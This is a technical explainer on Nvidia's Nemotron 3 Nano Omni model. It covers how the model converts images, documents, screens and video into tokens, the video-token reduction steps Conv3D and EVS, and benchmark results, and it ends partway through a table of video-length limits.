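# Nemotron 3 Nano Omni: how Nvidia's single model reads text, images, video and audio

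## What the model is and how its parts connect

Nemotron 3 Nano Omni is an AI model from Nvidia, the US chip company, that takes in text, images, video and sound and answers in text. Nvidia released it on 28 April 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and run it on their own hardware. It belongs to the Nemotron 3 family of language models. The white paper *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes three sizes, which from smallest to largest are Nano, Super and Ultra. "Omni" is short for omni-modal, the usual word for one model that accepts all four kinds of input.

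According to Nvidia's model card, *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni 30B A3B Reasoning BF16*, a request may contain mp4 video of up to two minutes, wav or mp3 audio of up to an hour, jpeg or png images, and text in English. Charts and screenshots go in as images. The interface does not accept PDF files, so the user has to convert their pages to images first. The output is always text, which can be a summary, a transcript with a time for every word, structured data in JSON format, or an instruction to another piece of software.

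Nvidia intends the model for agent systems, in which software carries out a task over many steps. It would interpret text, images, video and audio while other models plan and act. Nvidia's launch announcement gives the example of a customer-support agent that has to process a screen recording, call audio and data logs together.

### The basic parts

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which in ordinary text are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and does all its computing on those vectors. It can therefore also work with pictures and sound if another network turns a small square of a screen, or a fraction of a second of speech, into a vector of the right length and kind. The language model can then process that vector much as it would process a word.

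That conversion takes two steps. An encoder is a network that turns raw pixels or sound into vectors that describe them. These vectors are not yet usable, since their length and the meaning of their numbers depend on how that encoder was built and trained. A projector, a much smaller network, converts them into the form the language model reads. Nvidia's code documentation shows how simple the projectors are. Each one rescales the incoming vector *x*, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, sets negative values to zero and squares the rest, then multiplies by a second matrix. Leaving out any constant terms, that is:

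*y* = *W*₂ · max(0, *W*₁ · norm(*x*))²

The language model at the centre, called the backbone, is Nemotron 3 Nano 30B-A3B, which Nvidia had already released as a text-only model in December 2025. The technical report, *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), describes the whole layout as "encoder-projector-decoder". The backbone is the decoder, and it writes output one token at a time.

"30B-A3B" refers to about 30 billion parameters in total, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. The backbone is instead a mixture of experts: some of its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The amount of computing per token therefore depends mostly on the 3 billion active parameters. Memory is another matter. The next token may need different experts, so all of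 them have to stay loaded, and the full-precision version takes up 62 gigabytes. (The model card puts the total at 31 billion, and gives the same figure for the backbone alone, so it is not an exact count of every part.)

The backbone is also a hybrid, meaning that it combines two types of layer that handle earlier tokens differently. An attention layer compares each token with all earlier tokens. This is precise, but doubling the length of an input roughly quadruples the total number of comparisons. A Mamba-2 layer keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens and updates it at each new one. The computation per token stays the same however long the input is, but the summary cannot hold every detail.

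The context window is the most tokens the model can hold at once, including the question, the media, the model's reasoning and its answer. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni 30B A3B Reasoning BF16*, vLLM's setup guide for its open-source program for running such models, gives the limit as 262,144 tokens, or 256K. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's paper on the backbone, gives a limit of up to 1 million tokens for text alone, but Nvidia trained the omni-modal version with contexts of up to only 262,144 tokens.

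### One request, from file to answer

Suppose a customer makes a one-minute screen recording while describing a fault out loud, and a support worker then types, "Which button did the customer press before the error appeared?"

The program that serves the model first extracts still frames from the video. At two frames per second, a common setting for this model, a one-minute video yields 120 frames. The program also extracts the soundtrack, but only if a setting called `use_audio_in_video` is turned on. Nvidia's sample video request has it turned off, so anyone who copies the sample unchanged will get answers that ignore the soundtrack.

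The frames go to the vision encoder, C-RADIOv4-H, which reads an image in patches of 16 by 16 pixels. If the program scales each frame to roughly the area of a 512 by 512 pixel square, each frame has 1,024 patches. (A full-HD screen has about eight times as many pixels, so small lettering may become illegible.) An input step called Conv3D merges each pair of consecutive frames into one block, leaving 60 blocks. After encoding, another step packs each group of four patches into one, leaving 256 vectors per block. The vision projector then converts these into 60 × 256 = 15,360 video tokens.

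Sound goes through a separate encoder, which comes from the speech recognition model Parakeet and produces about 12.5 vectors per second. The audio projector then converts these vectors into tokens, so one minute of speech becomes around 750 tokens. The typed question needs no encoder and adds perhaps 15 tokens.

All of this goes into a single sequence. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*, picture and sound tokens alternate in time order, so the customer's words at 20 seconds sit close to what was on the screen at that moment. The request comes to roughly 16,000 tokens, about 6% of the context window. More than nine-tenths of them are video tokens, which helps explain why Nvidia put so much effort into reducing their number. An optional step, Efficient Video Sampling, can reduce it further by dropping video tokens that barely changed since the previous block.

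The backbone then processes the whole sequence with the same layers, since pictures, speech and typed words are by this stage all vectors of the same kind. When it reaches the word "button" in the question, its attention layers can draw on the patches that show a button and on the moment in the audio when the customer mentions an error. It then generates intermediate reasoning, unless the user turns reasoning off, followed by its answer, token by token.

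### What "unified" means here

Nvidia describes the model as unifying vision, audio and language, and says in a post for developers that it eliminates "the need for separate vision, speech, and language models". Users run one model instead of three, but it still contains a vision network, an audio network and a language model, each with its own development history.

The vision encoder comes from Nvidia's RADIO family, according to the architecture page in the *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* documentation. Nvidia trained the RADIO models to reproduce the outputs of several existing vision models, including CLIP, DINOv2 and SAM, so that one network could replace any of them. The audio encoder, Parakeet, was originally a speech-to-text model. Nvidia trained the backbone on 25 trillion tokens of text, and then trained it further as a text model, before training it on images. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Omni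 Training Recipe* confirms that the omni-modal training starts from a finished, released model.

The vision and audio encoders also work separately, and neither receives the other's input or the user's question. A frame therefore produces the same vectors whatever the user asks, and the backbone cannot recover any detail the encoder loses. The inputs are combined only in the sequence that the backbone processes.

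Partway through training, Nvidia adjusted the encoders, projectors and backbone together, so the encoders in the finished model differ from the versions it publishes separately. Someone rebuilding the model should load the encoder weights that come with it, because the originals may not work. The vision encoder's name is not a reliable way to identify it either, since it is RADIO v2.5-H in the code documentation but C-RADIOv4-H in the technical report and the model card.

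Nemotron 3 Nano Omni falls between two other designs. In the first, a chain of separate models, a speech recogniser writes a transcript, a vision model writes a description, and the language model receives only those texts. It would miss a hesitant tone of voice or an alarm in the background unless one of the other models had written it down. Nvidia argues that such chains lose both time and context. In the second design, a single network trains on text, images and sound together from the start. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni's backbone was not trained on sound from the start, but it receives sound as vectors rather than as a transcript, which is what Nvidia means when it writes that the model supports audio "natively".

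Nvidia says it built around a finished text model to keep that model's language ability intact and to make training cheaper and more stable. The technical report compares the two models on text-only tests, and the new one kept most of the language ability but was noticeably worse at mathematics and code. Its score on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 82.1, down from 89.1, and its score on the programming test LiveCodeBench was 63.2, down from 68.3. On MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge, the score fell only from 78.3 to 77.3, and instruction following and long-text reasoning improved.

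### What changed from the previous model

The model's predecessor is Nemotron Nano V2 VL, which Nvidia described in *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025). It had the same basic layout with only one encoder and one projector, and it handled text, images and video but not sound. The technical report for the new model lists five changes:

| | Nemotron Nano V2 VL | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Dense hybrid, 12B parameters | Mixture-of-experts hybrid, 30B-A3B |
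| Audio | None | Parakeet encoder with its own projector |
| Images | Cut into tiles of 512 × 512 pixels | Dynamic resolution: a variable number of patches that keeps the image's proportions |
| Video | Each frame encoded separately | Every two frames merged (Conv3D) |
| Context window | 128K tokens | 256K tokens |

The old backbone already combined Mamba and attention layers, and the new one adds a mixture of experts. The new model has more than twice as many parameters as its predecessor but uses only about a quarter as many for each token. On a single B200, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, it generates more than 500 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 250 for the old model.

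The new model no longer has to fit an image to a grid of squares or set aside patches for a small overview of the whole image. The maximum is still 13,312 patches per image, which in the old model came from up to 12 tiles plus the overview, at 1,024 patches each. For video, Conv3D halves the number of tokens. Efficient Video Sampling is not on the list because the old model already had it.

Nvidia also replaced the vision encoder, moving from the second generation of C-RADIO to the fourth, and greatly expanded the training data, but the list includes neither change. Because the two models differ in so many ways, it is hard to say what caused the improvement between them, which is large on some tests. The score rose from 11.1 to 47.4 on OSWorld, which tests operating a computer through its screen, and from 38.0 to 57.5 on MMLongBench-Doc, which asks questions about long documents. Conv3D is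 the only one of the five listed changes that Nvidia tested separately in the report. It cut the wait for the first word of an answer by 25% on an artificial test video of 512 frames, and lowered average accuracy by less than 0.2 points on benchmarks run with 128 frames per video.

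## Reading images, document pages, charts and screens

Photographs, scanned contracts, bar charts and screenshots all pass through the same vision encoder, C-RADIOv4-H. The model has no separate text-recognition step, so its ability to read a footnote or a button label depends on what the encoder's vectors capture and how many pixels the text still occupies when the image reaches the encoder.

### How Nvidia trained the vision encoder

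Vision models tend to be good at different things. A model trained to match photographs with captions can identify what a picture shows, but may be vague about the boundaries between objects. Running several models side by side would combine their strengths but take much more computation. To avoid this, RADIO trains one network to imitate several others, a form of distillation in which the existing models are the teachers and the new network is the student.

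Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)*, used three teachers for the current version:

- SigLIP2, a Google model that learned from images and their captions, ties the student's vectors more closely to language.
- DINOv3, a Meta model that learned from images without labels, provides a detailed description of each small area of an image.
- SAM3, also from Meta, traces the outlines of objects that a user names.

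The student nearly matches DINOv3 at labelling every pixel of a photograph by object type, scoring 55.2 against 55.9 on the ADE20K test with about a tenth of the parameters (631 million against 6.7 billion). It falls further short of SAM3. When Ranzinger and colleagues replaced SAM3's own encoder with the student, the average score on an object-outlining test fell from 54.1 to 44.7. They also found that using SAM3 as a teacher did not raise the student's scores on their chosen benchmarks.

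Heinrich, Ranzinger and colleagues (2024), in *RADIOv2.5*, describe how the training works. The student turns each training image into one summary vector for the whole image and one vector for each patch. Small adaptor networks, a pair for each teacher, convert those vectors into that teacher's format. The training then compares the results with what the teacher itself produces for the image, and adjusts the student to reduce the total error:

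*L* = Σₜ *λ*ₜ · (*S*ₜ + *P*ₜ)

Here *S*ₜ is the error on the summary vector for teacher *t*, *P*ₜ is the error summed over all patches, and *λ*ₜ is the weight given to that teacher. Nobody has to label the images, because the teachers' outputs serve as the answers. The training set contains 700 million images, according to the encoder's model card (Nvidia, 2026).

One difficulty is that a teacher whose outputs vary widely produces larger errors and can dominate the total. Ranzinger and colleagues measured how far each teacher's summary vectors spread around their average direction, and got 2.186 for DINOv3 but only 0.694 for SigLIP2. Without a correction, the student would have learned to match DINOv3 at the expense of SigLIP2, the teacher with the strongest link to language. They therefore divide the squared angle between the student's vector and the teacher's, *θ*ₜ², by that teacher's spread,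 *D*ₜ:

*S*ₜ = *θ*ₜ² / *D*ₜ

Image size caused another problem, which matters a great deal for documents. Early RADIO models learned from some teachers only at low resolution and from SAM only at high resolution, so the encoder produced one kind of vector for small images and another for large ones, with the change at around 512 pixels per side. Heinrich and colleagues fixed this by training against every teacher at both resolutions. C-RADIOv4 trains at ten sizes between 128 and 1,152 pixels. Its ADE20K score keeps rising beyond that range, from 57.0 at 1,024 pixels to 57.7 at 1,536.

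The C-RADIOv4 report tests the encoder on classifying photographs, outlining objects and judging three-dimensional shape, but includes no document or text-recognition scores. The closest evidence comes from the 2024 work, in which Heinrich and colleagues connected successive versions of an earlier encoder to a language model. Training at several resolutions raised the score on DocVQA, which asks questions about scanned pages, from 24.2 to 34.0. Replacing one teacher, OpenAI's CLIP, with the first SigLIP then raised it to 45.8. That replacement also raised the score on ChartQA, a test of chart reading, from 16.6 to 25.3, while the ADE20K score hardly changed. So the choice of teacher and the range of image sizes both affected reading, at least in that smaller set-up, and C-RADIOv4 has a newer SigLIP and a wider range of sizes. Nvidia then trained the encoder further on documents and screens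 as part of the omni-modal model.

The encoder's model card also warns that its vectors may not show which way an object points, such as whether a traffic sign points left or right. The same weakness could affect how the model reads arrows in a flow chart or the back and forward buttons in a browser. The warning applies to the encoder that Nvidia publishes separately, and the later training may have reduced the problem.

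### From an image to tokens

An image goes through five steps before the backbone processes it.

1. **Resizing.** The program keeps the image's proportions and adjusts its size so that it contains between 1,024 and 13,312 patches. For a square image, those limits correspond to 512 by 512 and about 1,840 by 1,840 pixels. An image between the limits stays close to its original size.
2. **Cutting.** The program divides the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each patch starts out as 768 numbers.
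3. **Encoding.** The patches pass through the encoder's 32 layers, in which attention compares patches with one another. The vector for a patch can therefore reflect its surroundings, so that a short vertical stroke may come out as part of a letter, a table border or the edge of a window.
4. **Merging.** An operation called pixel shuffle takes each block of two by two neighbouring patches and joins their four vectors end to end. A quarter as many vectors remain, each four times as long, so this step loses nothing.
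5. **Projecting.** The vision projector converts each long vector into a token that the backbone can read.

Each token therefore covers an area of 32 by 32 pixels, which gives a simple rule for estimating cost:

tokens ≈ width × height / 1,024

| Image | Size in pixels | Patches | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square image | 512 × 512 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Full-HD screen | 1920 × 1080 | about 8,100 | about 2,000 |
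| US letter page at 150 dots per inch | 1275 × 1650 | about 8,240 | about 2,060 |
| Largest square image | 1840 × 1840 | 13,225 | about 3,300 |

*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* gives the limits of 1,024 and 13,312 in "visual tokens", but these are counts of patches before the merge. Anyone who uses them to plan a request will overestimate the space an image takes by a factor of four.

The limits also determine how much detail survives. A US letter page reaches the upper limit at about 190 dots per inch. Scanning it at 300 adds no usable detail, because the program shrinks the image before encoding it. The program enlarges a small icon or thumbnail to at least 1,024 patches, which uses 256 tokens but adds no detail.

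The four-to-one merge is the same everywhere in the image, so a blank margin uses as many tokens as a dense table of the same area. Heinrich and colleagues pointed out this waste and tried merging vectors by similarity instead, which leaves more tokens for the parts with text. This raised their DocVQA score from 49.7 to 52.3. Nvidia kept the fixed merge for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, which makes the number of tokens easy to predict.

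### The tiling method it replaced

Many vision encoders accept images of only one size. Tiling cuts a larger image into squares of that size and encodes each separately. *Nemotron-H* (2025), Nvidia's report on an earlier model family, gives an example with tiles of 448 pixels per side. The program resizes an image to 1344 by 896 pixels, cuts it into three columns and two rows, and adds a small copy of the whole image, making seven tiles. It also inserts a text label for each tile so that the language model can infer how the tiles fit together. Nvidia found those labels crucial to accuracy.

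The predecessor, Nemotron Nano V2 VL, used tiles of 512 pixels per side. A wide financial table of 2400 by 500 pixels fits best into five tiles in a row, so the program would stretch it slightly, to 2560 by 512, and cut it in four places. A cut can run through the middle of a number, leaving "1," at the edge of one tile and "250" at the start of the next. The name of a row is in the leftmost tile and its last figure is in the rightmost. The encoder processes the two together only in the small copy, where the whole table is squeezed into a 512-pixel square and the lettering is about a fifth of its original width.

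No arrangement of up to twelve tiles exactly matches the proportions of a full-HD screenshot. The nearest is four by two, so the program would widen the screen by about 7% and flatten it by about 5%, then cut it horizontally through the middle. For a dialogue box in the centre of the screen, the text ends up in one tile and the buttons in another. To give a click position, the model then has to work out where a point in one tile lies on the original screen.

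Heinrich and colleagues note that, in general, splitting an image into more tiles leaves the encoder processing a smaller part of it at once, until it may lack the context to identify what a tile shows. With dynamic resolution, the encoder processes the whole table or screen in one pass, which also tends to use fewer tokens. A letter-size page at 150 dots per inch now takes about 2,060 tokens. Under the old rule it would fill all twelve tiles plus the overview, for 3,328 tokens.

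The saving requires more work in the encoder, because attention compares every patch with every other. For a full-HD screen, processing about 8,100 patches in one pass takes about seven times as many comparisons as processing it as nine separate tiles. Very wide images may also exceed the sizes Nvidia tested. The 2,400-pixel table is well within the patch limit, but Nvidia tested the separate encoder only up to 2,048 pixels.

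The one direct comparison of tiling with native resolution shows no clear gain in accuracy from native resolution. For *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL*, Nvidia trained otherwise similar versions of the old model with tiling and with whole images at their native resolution. Across ten scores, the tiled version averaged 75.0 and the native one 74.8. The native version did better on DocVQA (95.1 against 94.5) and on the Chinese part of OCRBench-V2, a broad test of text recognition (45.3 against 40.5), but worse on the English part (57.6 against 61.4).

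Nvidia traced some of the losses to small images, which the tiling program had been enlarging. When Nvidia resized images to the dimensions tiling would have used, but didn't cut them up, the average rose to 75.1. The drop on an older test, OCRBench, disappeared, but the gap on the English part of OCRBench-V2 remained. None of the ten scores came from tests on screenshots or multi-page documents, where the case against tiling is strongest.

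### What differs between a document, a chart and a screen

The encoder treats all three alike, but they differ in how the user prepares the input and in what the model has to write.

To give the model a document, the user first has to turn every page into an image. Nvidia's *nemotron-3-nano-omni-30b-a3b-reasoning* (2026), the page for the hosted version of the model, includes a sample script that converts a PDF at 150 dots per inch and asks for a summary of each page. The script's prompt tells the model, "Do not invent text you cannot read." The conversion discards any text stored in the PDF, so the model has to read even a clean digital file from pixels. A page of 500 words would take perhaps 700 tokens as plain text, about a third of what the image takes. But the image preserves the layout, tables, stamps and handwriting.

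The sample script sends each page in a separate request, even when the user asks it to process the whole file, and then joins the answers. This works for summaries or transcription, but not for questions that require comparing pages, such as whether the total on page 40 matches the table on page 12, because no single request contains both pages. To answer those questions, the user has to put all the relevant pages into one request.

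A hundred letter pages at 150 dots per inch take about 206,000 of the 262,144 tokens in the context window, leaving about 56,000 for the question, the reasoning and the answer. The practical limit may be lower, because Nvidia recommends a total of 210,000 tokens for long documents, with up to 20,480 of them for output, which leaves room for about 90 pages. Its general start-up command sets the total at 131,072, enough for about 50 pages with the same allowance for output. Halving the resolution to 75 dots per inch would cut each page to roughly 500 tokens, but ordinary 10-point type would then be about 10 pixels high, including the space above and below the letters.

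A chart is usually a single image and often takes fewer than 1,000 tokens, but it is difficult to read because much of the information is not written down. To find the year one line overtook another, the model has to match colours to a legend, follow both lines to where they cross, and read a position off an axis that may be labelled only every five years. Nvidia's image training includes numerical, comparative and trend questions of this kind, typically answered with a number or a short phrase.

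Users often want the model to act on a screen. The model can output only text, so it writes a click position as a pair of coordinates. Another program reads the coordinates, moves the pointer, clicks and takes a new screenshot for the next step. Nvidia trained the model directly on about 7,000 click-prediction problems with desktop, mobile and web screenshots, using a reward that falls as the predicted click gets farther from the target.

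Screens are difficult to read because targets such as icons are small. On a full-HD screen, a 24-by-24-pixel icon fits within a single token's area. A 4K screen, at 3840 by 2160 pixels, exceeds the patch limit, so the program shrinks it to about 64% of its width and height. The same icon is then about 15 pixels across, less than the width of one patch. Sending the relevant part of the screen as a separate crop would avoid this loss of detail. According to Nvidia's launch announcement, H Company used the model to build a computer-use agent that works with full-HD images, which are well below the patch limit.

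If the agent program keeps every full-HD screenshot, the screenshots from a 50-step task take up about 100,000 tokens, so the program may have to drop older ones during a long task.

### How much the results improved

Nvidia tested the new model and its predecessor with reasoning on and off. The table shows each model's better result on four tests, with scores out of 100.

| Test | What it asks | Nemotron Nano V2 VL | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni |
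|---|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc | Questions about long documents, some of which need evidence from several pages | 38.0 | 57.5 |
| CharXiv, reasoning part | Questions about charts from scientific papers that require combining or comparing information | 41.7 | 63.6 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Locate a described item on a high-resolution screen of professional software | 5.5 | 59.3 |
| OSWorld | Complete a task on a real computer system by operating its programs | 11.1 | 47.4 |

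These are large gains, but the model still misses about four in ten targets on ScreenSpot-Pro and fails more than half of the OSWorld tasks. It scores much higher, 93.4, on ScreenSpot-v2, a test with simpler screens. Qwen3-Omni, an open model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba, scores slightly higher on ScreenSpot-Pro (59.7) but lower on OSWorld (29.0) and MMLongBench-Doc (49.5).

Scores changed much less on tests of reading a single image. DocVQA rose from 94.7 to 95.6 and ChartQA from 89.8 to 90.3. TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, fell from 85.4 to 85.1, although *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* describes significant improvements "across all benchmarks". The old model could already read a clear page well. Most of the progress is in finding the right page, drawing conclusions from it, and locating things on a screen.

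Nvidia also publishes a list of percentage improvements that is easy to misread. It gives the gain on OSWorld as 76.58% because it divides the increase by the new score. Dividing by the old score, as is usual, gives 327%. The list overstates the gain on the English part of OCRBench-V2 because it uses the old model's score with reasoning on, 54.8. With reasoning off, the old model scored 62.0, so the improvement to 67.0 is 5 points, not 12.

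How much dynamic resolution contributed to the progress is unknown, because the backbone and training data also changed. On the CharXiv reasoning questions, the gain is 7.4 points when both models answer without reasoning and 22.3 when both use it. Each model's encoder produces the same vectors with or without reasoning, so better reasoning by the backbone probably accounts for much of the improvement on charts.

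The old model's tiling probably isn't the main reason for its low scores on screen tasks. It scored about 40 on the original ScreenSpot test, while *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* lists 87.5 for InternVL3.5, a model of similar size from the family whose tiling method Nvidia had adopted. A shortage of suitable training examples seems a likelier cause, and Nvidia greatly expanded its screen data for the new model.

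Training also focused much more on long documents. The old model's last training stage used long texts, while the new model's used about 31 billion tokens of long visual material, including reports and presentations, some of them 100 pages or longer. Dynamic resolution may have helped by using fewer tokens per page. The 100-page file that now fits in the context window would have taken about 333,000 tokens under the old rule.

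## Reading video

Nemotron 3 Nano Omni handles a video as a series of still images. A full-HD frame would take about 2,000 tokens, so the whole context window would hold only about 130 frames, or just over a minute of video at two frames per second. The model therefore works with smaller frames, and it merges or drops much of their content before the backbone processes them.

### From a video file to tokens

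The program that serves the model samples frames at regular intervals, set by a rate (such as two frames per second) and a maximum number (such as 256). It discards the frames in between before any network processes the video.

The program then resizes every frame to the same number of patches. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*, Nvidia picked that number at random from 256, 512, 768 and 1,024 during training, so that users can trade sharpness for more frames. A frame of 1,024 patches takes 256 tokens, and one of 256 patches takes 64.

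Even at 1,024 patches, a full-HD frame shrinks to roughly 683 by 384 pixels, so letters 24 pixels high end up less than 9 pixels high. Anyone who needs the model to read small text in a video would do better to extract the frame and send it as an image.

Next, Conv3D merges the frames in pairs. For a still image, the encoder's input layer multiplies the 768 numbers in each patch by a matrix of learned weights to produce one vector. For a video, it takes the patches at the same position in two consecutive frames, which together contain 1,536 numbers, and still produces one vector. The merged pair of frames is called a tubelet. Because the merging happens in the input layer, it halves the work of both the encoder and the backbone.

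The encoder and projector then turn each tubelet into tokens, as they would for an image. vLLM's *nano nemotron vl*, the code that prepares inputs for the model, also gives each tubelet a short text label with the times of its two frames. Without these labels, the backbone's input would not directly show whether two tubelets were one second or one minute apart.

According to the architecture page in the *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* documentation, Conv3D gives the backbone "real motion features". It may do so for small movements, but this input layer only combines patches at the same position in two consecutive frames. At two frames per second, a person who crosses the picture in five seconds moves about four patches between frames. The person's two positions end up in different vectors, and later layers have to connect them. Nvidia's tests show that Conv3D saves time, but not that it makes the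 model more accurate.

### How Efficient Video Sampling works

The last step before the backbone, Efficient Video Sampling (EVS), is optional. Bagrov, Khvedchenia and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Video Sampling*, designed it for footage with a lot of repetition, such as hours of security video of the same wall. In Nemotron 3 Nano Omni it works as follows:

1. Compare each token with the token at the same position in the previous tubelet. The score is the cosine dissimilarity of the two vectors *a* and *b*, which is 0 if they point in the same direction and rises as they diverge:

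   *d* = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

2. Give every token in the first tubelet the maximum score, so that the backbone always receives one complete picture.
3. Rank all the tokens in the video together, from the highest score to the lowest.
4. Drop the lowest-scoring share *q*, called the pruning rate, and send the rest to the backbone.

Suppose a video has four tubelets, each with only four tokens in a row, at positions A, B, C and D. A ball rolls from A to C across a plain background and then stops. With *q* = 0.5, EVS keeps 8 of the 16 tokens:

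| Tubelet | Position of the ball | Positions that changed | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | No earlier tubelet | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | B | A, B | A, B |
| 3 | C | B, C | B, C |
| 4 | C | None | None |

Position A counts as changed in the second tubelet because the ball has left it. The backbone receives the whole scene once and after that only the changes. If *q* were 0.75, the four tokens of the first tubelet would use up the whole allowance, and the backbone would not receive the ball's movement. A real video has far more tubelets, so the first one uses only a tiny part of the allowance.

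EVS uses a single ranking for the whole video, so busy moments keep more tokens than quiet ones. But it drops a fixed share of the tokens, so at *q* = 0.5 it drops half of them even if the camera is moving and the whole picture changes. Bagrov and colleagues write that the number of remaining tokens grows more slowly than the length of the video, but with a fixed share dropped, it grows in proportion to the number of frames.

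EVS also compares each tubelet only with the one before it. If a progress bar fills slowly, each step may be too small to rank highly, even though the bar changes completely over the video. EVS also doesn't use the user's question, so it may drop the tokens the question is about. Bagrov and colleagues list question-dependent pruning as future work.

They also tried comparing raw pixels instead of the encoder's vectors. The vectors did at least as well in eight of nine tests, and Nvidia uses them in this model.

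### From 141,000 tokens to 42,000

Nvidia gives token counts for a video of 512 frames, each 512 by 512 pixels. Most of each total follows from the figure of 256 tokens per frame or tubelet:

| Steps used | Calculation | Video tokens | Total reported by Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 512 frames × 256 | 131,072 | about 141,000 |
| Conv3D | 256 tubelets × 256 | 65,536 | about 75,000 |
| Conv3D and EVS at *q* = 0.5 | 65,536 × 0.5 | 32,768 | about 42,000 |

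Each total includes 9,000 to 10,000 tokens that are not video tokens. Most of them are probably time labels and the markers around each tubelet, at about 18 tokens per frame. Conv3D halves the number of labels, but each label then includes two times, and EVS doesn't shorten the labels. At *q* = 0.9, only about 6,600 video tokens would remain, fewer than the labels and markers use.

### What the savings cost in accuracy

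Nvidia tested the four combinations of Conv3D and EVS on four sets of video questions: DailyOmni, LongVideoBench, Video-MME and WorldSense. It used the full-precision (BF16) weights with reasoning off, and averaged three runs. It separately measured the time to first token (the wait before the answer begins) on an artificial 512-frame video.

| Steps used | Average score, 128 frames | Average score, 256 frames | Time to first token |
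|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 66.23 | 66.72 | 7,969 ms |
| EVS at *q* = 0.5 | 66.21 | 66.92 | 6,452 ms |
| Conv3D | 66.06 | 66.64 | 5,984 ms |
| Both | 65.78 | 66.32 | 5,313 ms |

Together, the two steps cut the wait by a third and the average score by a little under half a point. With 256 frames, the DailyOmni score fell by 1.2 points, while the Video-MME score rose by 1.0. Nvidia does not report how much the three runs varied, and some of these differences may be noise.

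The model can also use the savings to process more frames. With both steps, it scored about the same on 256 frames as it did on 128 frames with neither (66.32 against 66.23). The encoder processes the same number of patches both times, but the backbone receives half as many video tokens with 256 frames, so the total computation is lower.

The figures for Conv3D may not reflect a fair comparison, because Nvidia does not explain how it made the version without it. Conv3D is part of the model during training as well as in use, so a fair comparison needs a second model trained without it. Nvidia may have trained one, or it may have fed each frame separately into the finished model, like a still image. In the second case, the model would have been processing video in a way it had not trained for. Its scores could then be too low, which would make Conv3D seem to lower scores less than it does.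 EVS doesn't have this problem, since Nvidia can switch it on and off without retraining.

### Why the time falls less than the tokens

Together, the two steps cut the total number of tokens by 70% but the wait by only 33%. One reason is that EVS acts after the encoder, so the encoder still processes every tubelet. Conv3D halves the encoder's work, but a large part of the wait seems to depend on neither the encoder nor the backbone.

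Nvidia's figures allow a rough estimate of how the original 8 seconds were spent. EVS shortened the wait by 20 to 23 milliseconds for every 1,000 tokens it removed. At that rate, the backbone accounts for about 3 seconds. Conv3D saved about half a second more than its effect on the backbone explains, so the encoder probably took about one second before Conv3D halved its work. The remaining 4 seconds or so, which cutting tokens doesn't shorten, presumably include decoding the video, resizing 512 frames and moving them to the chip.

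Bagrov and colleagues found a similar gap on a model with a 7-billion-parameter language model. At *q* = 0.75, the language model's part of the wait fell from 189 to 48 milliseconds, the basis for their claim of a fourfold speed-up, but the whole wait fell only from 314 to 177 milliseconds. They note that EVS helps less when the language model is small, because the encoder then takes up a larger share of the total time. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni has only about 3 billion active parameters.

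Pruning inside the encoder would save more. In *Unified Spatio-Temporal Token Scoring for Efficient Video VLMs*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small module that removes half the vision tokens from both the encoder and the language model. They report a 62% gain in efficiency and a 0.7% drop in average performance across 13 video tasks. Unlike EVS, the module has to be trained before a user can add it to an existing model.

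### Choosing the pruning rate

Nvidia also tested higher pruning rates, keeping Conv3D on in every test. LongVideoBench, which includes questions about particular moments in long videos, was the most sensitive to pruning of the four benchmarks.

| *q* | Average score, 128 frames | Average score, 256 frames | LongVideoBench, 256 frames | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No EVS | 66.06 | 66.64 | 67.2 | 5,984 ms |
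| 0.5 | 65.78 | 66.32 | 66.6 | 5,313 ms |
| 0.7 | 65.41 | 65.82 | 65.4 | 5,124 ms |
| 0.8 | 64.87 | 65.47 | 64.8 | 5,182 ms |
| 0.9 | 62.85 | 63.47 | 61.0 | 4,883 ms |
| 0.95 | 60.29 | 61.36 | 57.9 | 4,804 ms |

The average score drops very little at settings up to 0.7 but clearly at 0.9. The LongVideoBench score may drop most because its videos last up to an hour. 256 frames taken from an hour of video are about 14 seconds apart, so consecutive tubelets have less in common and EVS has less repetition to remove.

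Raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.7 shortens the wait by only about 4%, so there is little reason to go above 0.5 for speed alone. A higher rate does free memory, which may matter on a small chip or with many users at once. Nvidia's general start-up command sets the rate to 0.5, but its command for the DGX Spark, a desktop computer, leaves the setting out, so EVS stays off unless the user adds it.

Extra training might make higher pruning rates usable. When Bagrov and colleagues briefly trained a model with random rates, its Video-MME score at *q* = 0.75 fell by 2.8% instead of 6.9%. Nvidia calls EVS a "runtime-only feature" in Nemotron 3 Nano Omni and describes no such training for it.

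It is also unclear how much the choice of tokens matters. Bagrov and colleagues compared EVS with dropping 75% of tokens at random, and the random method scored higher on Video-MME at all three frame counts (66.0 against 65.3 with 128 frames). EVS scored higher on MVBench, another set of video questions (69.0 against 65.3 with 32 frames). Their conclusion that EVS "consistently outperforms" the alternatives is therefore too strong. Nvidia has not published the same comparison for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. The model's scores may hold up partly because video contains so many spare tokens that almost any method could remove half of them.

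### How long a video can be

Nvidia and vLLM give several different limits:

| Where the limit applies | Frames | Length of video |
|---|---|---|
| Training, earlier stages with video | Up to 64 | Mostly short clips |
| Training, later stages | Up to 256 | Includes longer videos |
| Model card, 1080p video | Up to 128, at 1 per second | Up to 2 minutes |
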